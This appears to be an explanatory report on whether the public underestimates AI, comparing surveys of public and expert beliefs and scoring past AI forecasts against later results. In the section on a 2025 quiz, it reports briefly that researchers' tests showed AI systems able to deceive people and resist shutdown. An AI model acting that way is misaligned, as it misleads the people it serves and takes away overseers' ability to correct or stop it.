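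Some AI systems have not been released. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Someone who tests every public model may therefore still underestimate the frontier, though the report does not establish how large the gap is in months.

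This delay may grow beyond the few weeks that VandeHei and Allen described. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and staff at the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal. People would then fall further behind the frontier however closely they followed AI, and would have to rely on disclosures from companies and outside assessors.

### How much delay each layer adds

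The dates above allow rough estimates of how old or restricted the system is, not counting the time since a person last used it.

| What separates people from the frontier | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Companies have not yet released the strongest models | Usually weeks; possibly longer for models held back for safety |
| Free users receive a new generation later | One day to one month in 2026 |
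| Free users receive a smaller model | Small for factual questions; unknown for hard problems |
| Users stay with an old default, as with GPT-4o in August 2025 | About 15 months |
| A product runs on an old model, as voice mode did in April 2026 | About two years |

The 15 months run from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to the launch of GPT-5. This may be slightly too long, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o in between. The delays also cannot all be added together for one person, because someone using the old voice mode got its model whether or not they had the latest one in text chat.

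If capability doubles every seven months, a system one month behind the frontier has about 91% of the frontier's capability. A system 15 months behind has 23%, and one two years behind has 9%. As before, these percentages apply to programming and similar tasks. An old default or a neglected product can therefore matter far more than the month free users wait for a new generation.

In the earlier sticky-information example, people update on models six months behind the frontier. That lag is too short for anyone who relied on voice mode in April 2026. It may be about right for a free user in October, depending on how far Luna trails the strongest models on hard problems, which is unclear from the available figures. The gap can't be measured in months for people who have never used an agent, because they have no experience with agents that could become outdated.

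Some people would be unimpressed even if they had access to the strongest public systems. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that none met its standard for an employee. In tests published the previous month, frontier models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at more open-ended parts of the work. An office worker who tried the best model for a week could reasonably conclude that it still could not do their job.

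### What use can and cannot show about belief

Usage records show what people had the chance to see, but not what they concluded from it. A free user who reads about mathematical proofs by AI may have an accurate idea of the frontier, while a subscriber who only uses Copilot to tidy emails may not. People who never use AI still form opinions from news, colleagues and videos. Nor do the records show whether light users underrate AI or have correctly judged that it is of little use to them.

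To test whether the model people use affects their beliefs about AI, researchers could give a stronger model to randomly chosen free users, then compare their estimates of what AI can do with those of free users who kept the old one. Comparing free and paying users would not isolate the model's effect, because enthusiasts are more likely to pay and people on an employer's plan often do different work.

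Epoch AI has ChatGPT histories from 5,000 US survey panelists, covering December 2022 to December 2025. Researchers could ask the same people what they think AI can do, then check whether wrong answers match the abilities of the models each person had used, or whether people who used the same models at the same time believe quite different things.

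## Surveys of what people think AI can do

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions about AI to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees, who build frontier models and use them every day. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, though they should have disagreed if the public judged AI by old or weak systems. Their answers about the future were very different. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

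### Agreement about the present

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary for Korean programmers, describes how the survey worked. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional. They were to judge only what was technically possible, whether or not companies would use AI that way.

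The similar answers are the best evidence so far that the public is not far behind. They are hard to reconcile with the sticky-information example, in which the average person pictured about a third of what the frontier could do. But eight such judgements are a coarse measure, because they reveal outdated beliefs only on tasks AI has recently learned to do. Suppose AI could do five of the tasks in August 2025 and a sixth a year later. Someone whose picture was a year old would be wrong only about the sixth and still get seven out of eight right. If Anthropic had asked how long a programming task AI could finish, the same person's answer would have been ten times too short at METR's recent rate of growth.

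Matching percentages don't guarantee correct answers. If AI can do a task and 60% of each group say so, their percentages match, but 40% of each group is mistaken. Errors can also cancel out, as they did when people predicted ChatGPT's maths answers.

The agreement is between Anthropic's employees and the US adults who felt able to judge. US adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left them out of the results for that question. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The adults who answered "don't know" may know the least about AI, but people with no opinion about what AI can do don't have an outdated one.

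The polling company Morning Consult ran the US survey using an online panel that people choose to join. It weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Weighting cannot account for adults who never go online, or for panel members being more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and income. Both problems probably make the public look better informed than it is.

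### Disagreement about 2030

The table compares the two groups' main answers. The first three rows are about the future, and the fourth is about people's present experience. Anthropic produced the last row by entering each person's answers into an economic model.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
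| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The question about a Nobel-level discovery gives the cleanest comparison, because adults and staff were predicting the same event. Excluding "don't know" answers does not explain the gap. If 12% to 21% of adults gave that answer to this question too, then 31% to 34% of all adults expected such a discovery. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" had expected it, the total would be at most 52%, compared with 91% of staff.

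The questions about people's own work are harder to interpret because the two groups do different jobs. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage, notes that US workers are more likely than Anthropic's staff to do manual or service jobs. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more. A roofer who answers 10% and a programmer who answers 80% may have the same view of AI. Some of the gap between 28% and 75% is therefore due to the difference in jobs. Comparing Anthropic's staff with programmers and office workers elsewhere would show how much.

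The groups have similar beliefs about what AI can do now, but their answers about time saved show that their experience of it differs. Staff were more than twice as likely to say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time. They have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. They may also choose better tasks for AI, or overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. According to PyTorchKR, beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied economic growth. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups differ in their experience of AI and probably not in their theories of the labour market.

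This fits the idea that weak tools lead to low expectations, but doesn't prove it. Respondents were not randomly assigned to use better AI, and people who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

By most standards, the public's expectations are not low. The implied growth rate of 5.4% is more than twice the US economy's 2.2% in the previous year. Expectations may also be rising. When Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would not usually produce a five-point increase in samples of this size, but a slightly different mix of panel members could have. The implied growth rate rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

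### Why staff opinion is not the right answer

Anthropic's employees know things about the frontier that outsiders cannot, so it would have been sensible to trust them over the public if the two groups had disagreed about whether an existing model could do a certain task. But their view of 2030 is a forecast, and no one can check it yet.

Anthropic's staff also make their forecasts from an unusual workplace. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told Business Insider that the company was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside it may show what will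 happen elsewhere. If he is right, the staff are useful guides. But Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI, writes a great deal of software and can change its own tools when they fall short. A hospital or a building firm may not follow the same path eighteen months later, or at all.

The growth figure is a good reason for doubt. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year. The median employee's answers imply 17.1% in 2030. But that number came from the model, and no employee had to forecast it. If Moll and Imas are right, the fault could therefore lie in the model rather than in the employees' beliefs about AI.

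Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI and a finding that insiders expect far more from AI than the public does makes its products sound powerful. Its employees' pay depends on the company's success. These interests don't make the answers dishonest, and some answers are bad publicity for the company. For example, most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected it to be around 8% or lower.

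Claude users seem to fall between the two groups. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them. The breakdown is less striking than the headline. About 33% thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job. So about half thought AI could already do at least 30% of their tasks, slightly more than the average US worker expected it to do by 2030. Claude users are richer than most Americans and chose the product, so their jobs and enthusiasm differ from the average.

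### A quiz on what AI can already do

A quiz can show whether people's beliefs are correct, while comparing two groups' opinions shows only whether they differ. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a quiz from the polling firm Bryson Gillette. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it.

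Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) grouped people by how many questions they answered correctly. It rated 24% of them high (12 to 16 correct), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low (7 or fewer), so the average score must have been between about 8 and 12.

If answers were marked only on whether they correctly separated "already can" from everything else, someone who tossed a coin for each item would average 8 correct answers. About 4% of such guessers would score high, 56% moderate and 40% low. The public did clearly better than that, mainly because far fewer people scored low. But a moderate score doesn't prove moderate knowledge, since more than half of guessers would get one.

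Most people knew that AI could recommend films and products and translate correctly, and many knew that it could not run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. They did worst on deception, which just under half knew AI was capable of, and on resisting shutdown, which even fewer knew about. Ordinary users see AI translate and recommend things, but the evidence that it can deceive people or resist shutdown came mainly from researchers' tests, which they have no reason to come across.

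The public underrated AI on these two items, but the total score cannot show whether it did so in general. If the list were evenly balanced, a person who ticked "already can" for everything could get the same score as a person who ticked "never" for everything, even though the first overrates AI and the second underrates it.

High and moderate scorers' use of AI was similar to that of adults overall, which is surprising if experience corrects people's beliefs about AI. Low scorers were more likely never to have used AI tools (29%), but their use was otherwise similar too. Nearly half of high scorers (47%) were 55 or older, while 36% of low scorers were under 35. The groups differed more clearly in education. Some 53% of high scorers had been to college, compared with 22% of low scorers. People may have learned about AI's abilities from reading rather than use, which would also explain why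 they knew about deception.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more worried about it. Among high scorers, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Some of that gap arises because low scorers were generally less inclined to call anything a good reason. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. But across the six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI in the survey, the gap was larger for risks. High scorers were on average 25 points more likely than low scorers to accept a risk as a good reason not to develop it, and 8 points more likely to accept a benefit as a good reason to develop it.

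High scorers were also keener on regulation, most often favouring rules like those for medicines, with extensive testing before release. Low scorers preferred heavy regulation too, but they were the only group whose first choice to decide how AI should develop was the technology companies building it. Among low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI and 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning.

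Some of these answers contradict each other. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so at least 52% must have backed it, and some of them must have backed unrestricted development too. Careless answering might explain this. People who rush through an online survey agreeing with everything will claim to be experts, support every policy and score badly on a quiz. A few of them could make low scorers look more relaxed about AI than they are, and self-described experts look less knowledgeable. The survey is decent evidence that people's claims to know a lot about AI are a poor guide to what they know. It is weaker evidence that learning about AI makes people want more regulation, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

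### An answer key that expires

The correct answer to a question on such a quiz can change from "cannot yet" to "already can" at any time, but it rarely changes back, because AI rarely loses an ability. If a researcher repeated the quiz in December 2026 with the answer key from autumn 2025, the people with the most current knowledge could lose points for correct answers.

The item about running a successful company is the most likely to go out of date. It probably still holds, since none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November 2026 met its standard for a single employee. For the item on genuine emotions, the answer key records the most common opinion among people who study the subject, because no agreed test can detect an emotion in a machine. A respondent who disagreed with the key may have misunderstood how chatbots work or may hold a minority position in philosophy,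 and the survey response doesn't show which.

The respondents also read descriptions of two more advanced kinds of AI and estimated when each would arrive. Expert-level AI meant systems that match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. These answers suggest that many respondents expected rapid progress. But they had just read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, which may have made it seem closer. They could also answer that expert-level AI already existed, so the 49% for that question may include people who overrated the AI of 2025.

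### Where the public rates AI highly

The largest of these surveys suggests that many people thought well of AI's abilities even in 2025. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans that November and December for the first Anthropic Public Record, a series of opinion surveys. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that about three quarters rated AI at least as good as humans at research, but that most did not want it in their own work. For service and support, 44% rated AI at least as good as humans, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*.

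It is unclear whether three quarters is too high, because people could have meant different things by "research". Those who meant finding and summarising information had good reason to rate AI highly, since it was already very quick at both. But anyone thinking of a scientist's research was overrating AI, which at the end of 2025 could not carry out a project of several days on its own. Under either meaning, the answer is evidence against the idea that most Americans think AI is useless. The lower rating for customer service may reflect people's experience with automated systems. Nearly everyone has been stuck with one, and they are often simple systems that have little to do with modern language models.

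People can also overrate AI because they misunderstand how it produces an answer. In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, nearly half of the Americans surveyed thought ChatGPT looked up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. A language model actually builds its answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, sometimes after searching the web.

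The database idea could lead people both to trust AI too much and to underestimate it. Someone has usually checked a database entry, so a user who believes in one has little reason to suspect that a chatbot's fluent medical advice is invented. The same user would have trouble imagining AI doing anything new, and could dismiss a report about its mathematics, because a machine that only retrieves stored answers cannot prove an unproved theorem or write a new program. The idea was never correct for ChatGPT, so it does not count as lag. Searchlight asked how AI works, not what it can do, so how many people draw either conclusion remains a guess.

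Someone who believes a chatbot has real feelings may expect loyalty or sympathy from it, and rely on it for support it cannot give. The quiz result suggests that many Americans do not believe chatbots have feelings. Anthropic's survey also suggests this, since AI as a therapist and a cure for loneliness was the least popular of the hopes people could choose.

### Approval is not knowledge

Commentators often cite another pair of surveys as proof that the public does not understand AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with about a thousand AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

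That large gap is in people's answers to whether AI will be good for the country. Their answers depend partly on what they think AI will be able to do, but also on who they think will own it, what they expect governments to do about it, and how much they value things like privacy or steady work. An expert who expects to do well out of AI and a translator who expects to lose work to it may answer differently while making the same prediction about the technology.

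Pew's results on jobs also make it harder to attribute the gap to ignorance. In its 2024 surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. If people doubted that AI could do much, they should have been less worried than the experts about losing work to it. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, however, the company's staff expected more unemployment than the public did. The two comparisons give opposite results, so there is no single "expert view" of jobs for the public to lag behind.

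The fears people report also imply that they think AI is capable. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Americans are willing to use AI for daily chores but worry that it will erode human abilities and that no one can control it. Someone who fears that people will stop thinking for themselves must believe that AI is good enough to do some of that thinking. Anthropic (2026) found similar worries in the Public Record. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. When asked for their three main hopes, 48% of the same people chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, which would require a very capable AI.

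In Pew's surveys, experts and the public both wanted more personal control over how AI affects their lives, and both worried that government regulation would not go far enough. The people who understand AI best also want tighter rules, which suggests that dislike of AI does not come mainly from not understanding it.

### Is capability the right thing to ask about?

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that what AI can do is worth knowing. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton University team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, thinks people in the field pay it too much attention. He and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, as organisations learn to use it and rebuild their work around it. In their view, what matters for most people is how useful AI is in practice, which test scores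 measure poorly.

In a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He accepted that AI's abilities are growing and that jobs will change radically, and he took seriously the possibility that AI could begin to improve itself, which might break the normal pattern. On his view, an office worker who says that AI makes little difference to the job is better informed about what matters than an engineer who knows the latest benchmark results. Benedict Evans's point about occasional users of ChatGPT supports the same conclusion.

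Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI and is one of the economists behind the expectations survey, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

The objection may also explain the survey results. Anthropic told people to consider only what was technically possible when they judged the eight tasks, and the groups agreed about what AI could already do. When asked about their own jobs, people may have considered what would actually happen at work. A nurse could believe that AI will be able to take notes, plan shifts and check doses by 2030, but still give a low figure because she knows how slowly her hospital approves new software. Her answer would look like scepticism about AI, although it would be a sound forecast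 about the hospital. This cannot explain the disagreement over Nobel-level discoveries, because that question does not depend on anyone's employer.

Evidence from companies supports Narayanan's explanation of why useful AI takes time. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise people's roles around AI. Few of the companies had laid people off, but they were hiring less. All were paying customers, so they probably found AI more useful than the average firm does, yet even they could not simply add it to their existing work.

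But the same finding weakens the inference from "AI doesn't help me much" to "AI can't do much". A worker whose company has not reorganised anything will get little from even a very capable system, and that correct impression of the benefit teaches the worker almost nothing about what the system can do. If the company reorganises next year, the benefit could jump without any change in the AI, which would surprise anyone who had treated benefit and capability as the same.

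People may also misjudge how useful AI is. The best evidence comes from a nationally representative survey that asked US workers which tasks they use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers in many occupations use AI, but that within most occupations and tasks fewer than half do. If each worker had correctly judged whether AI was useful for the job, people doing very similar work should mostly have made the same choice. The split could mean that some users gain very little or that some non-users are missing a benefit, but differences in employers' rules, access to paid tools and skill could also produce it. Low use is therefore a poor measure of how useful AI could be.

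The strongest reason to care about capability is that some consequences of AI don't depend on most people adopting it. A hospital benefits from a new system only after thousands of staff have changed how they work, but one criminal group with a capable model can attack the hospital's computers straight away. A drug discovered with AI's help could reach patients who have never used a chatbot. Someone deciding whether to buy a subscription needs to know how useful AI is in practice, but a voter deciding how strictly governments should test new models needs to know what the strongest systems can do, including the abilities that people in the quiz knew least about.

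## Forecasts checked against results

Many earlier forecasts about AI can now be checked, unlike the answers people gave about 2030. The results show whether experts, like the public, are slow to see how fast AI improves.

Someone can be wrong about next year's AI and still have an up-to-date picture of today's AI. One surprise does not prove poor judgement either, because if a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 2% chance, one of them should happen on average. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

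### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Forecasters underestimated language models even before most people had heard of them. MATH is a standard test of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published the results of a forecasting contest he had organised. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022.

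That same year the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a much larger tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular threats to humanity or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events. The two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

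By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
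| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, these odds give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But a general advance in language models raises every score. If a single advance caused all four results, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four separate probabilities. The tournament is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated language models, but the four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

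The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, and their score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. That score covers weapons and energy as well as AI, so it does not show that the public underestimated AI more than the other groups did. Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities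 that change slowly.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives their median answer as about 2054, 30 years away. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, a number theorist at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to DeepTech's Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a computer check of the whole proof succeeded.

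Researchers' better-known forecasts, about when AI will outdo people at everything, cannot be checked yet. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) asked 2,778 researchers questions repeated almost word for word from 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date moved from 2061 to 2047 over those seven years.

The same review mentions an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the current date. Researchers put it 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, so their estimate shrank rather than staying fixed. But the exact years deserve little weight, because each respondent gave only three points on a curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the published date depends on how analysts fill in the rest of each curve and combine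 the curves.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put monthly questions about AI to the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel, known as LEAP, began with 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

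These experts forecast progress in mathematics more accurately than the researchers of 2024 did. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a 20% chance that it would do so by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

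The table shows LEAP questions that events have already settled or overtaken. Most are about the best result achieved by the end of 2026. That result can only rise until then, so the final errors may be larger than those shown.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert, late 2025) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
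| The same score, end of 2030 | 33% (median expert, late 2025) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% (most panellists, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 (spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
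| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did somewhat better. He scores his own five forecasts by the same standard and admits that two were much too slow.

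The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says in a note that the score came from 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Those four had not all solved the same problem, though, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

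FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, is much larger, but it too has had faults. In June 2026 its maintainers corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Faulty answers could have lowered earlier scores, so part of the later jump may come from the corrections. A benchmark also contains only problems with known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, which is one reason he gave such low odds of a Millennium problem being solved.

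### Experts and the public on the same question

The question about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, allows the closest comparison of the three groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before the survey ended, AI had passed the public's median forecast for December and almost reached the medians of the other two groups.

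METR's January doubling times, about 131 days since 2023 and 197 days over the whole record, would have produced better forecasts. If the horizon at 80% reliability grew at the same rate as the standard measure, the trend since 2023 pointed to 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and the whole-record trend to 3.7 hours. All three groups' forecasts were close to the lower figure. Todd describes making a similar mistake in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and so often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends.

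The public's near-term forecast was barely lower than the experts'. The groups differed more on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Exponential growth bias cannot fully explain the public's answer. If the horizon rose from 1.5 hours to 3 by the end of 2026 and then continued in a straight line, gaining the same number of hours every month, it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's date. People either expected progress to slow sharply or answered the two questions without connecting them.

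The public's estimates also changed least. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average estimate by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Nobody can check these answers until 2040, so the larger revisions were not necessarily better.

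Some widely quoted LEAP figures are not forecasts of events. The Forecasting Research Institute had presented one result, 23% for very rapid progress by 2030, as a probability. Panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. The Institute corrected its description after a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

In February 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to beat the best humans on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, the Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference there between AI agents and skilled human forecasters (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). This result doesn't show that AI has beaten the best humans, so the forecast could still prove right. In a separate contest,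 ten professionals beat a team of AI forecasters by 20 points per question in the spring of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### Forecasts that were too high

Famous predictions about AI have often failed in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, counts this as a miss. It also counts as misses Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.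 Of the tracker's five settled forecasts, only the one that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true.

That record is a poor guide to forecasts in general, because the Ledger chooses what it calls the "loudest public predictions". People are more likely to remember a confident prediction that failed than a cautious one that turned out too low. How far a forecast misses its date also matters. Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

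Hinton's mistake may be part of a pattern in which people underestimate what AI can do on tests but overestimate how soon anyone will use it. Driverless cars seem to fit this pattern. Companies missed many promised dates, and in late 2024 these cars still provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to Wladawsky-Berger.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median answers from a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. The survey is a fairer test because respondents predicted both kinds of result for the end of 2025.

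| Measure | Value in the survey | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
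| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts do not fit the pattern. The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clearly too low and one somewhat too high, but the revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Customers adopted AI faster than even this group expected, although half of its members thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

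The revenue error came partly from old information. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of Epoch AI's figure would have given $21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold over the following year.

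Other evidence also suggests that AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. In September 2026 Anthropic's revenue rate was about $65 billion, above the $38 billion for the largest AI company in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Yet Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People have therefore tended to underestimate AI's abilities and sales, while some of its most prominent builders overestimated how soon it would do whole jobs.

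### Mathematicians in 2026

As AI moves into mathematics, experts in the field are changing their minds about it. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told *The New York Times* that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), did not disagree but warned that this could change quickly. A few months earlier he would have said that AI had never proved a new theorem, but that was no longer true. He compared AI to a graduate student near the start of their career.

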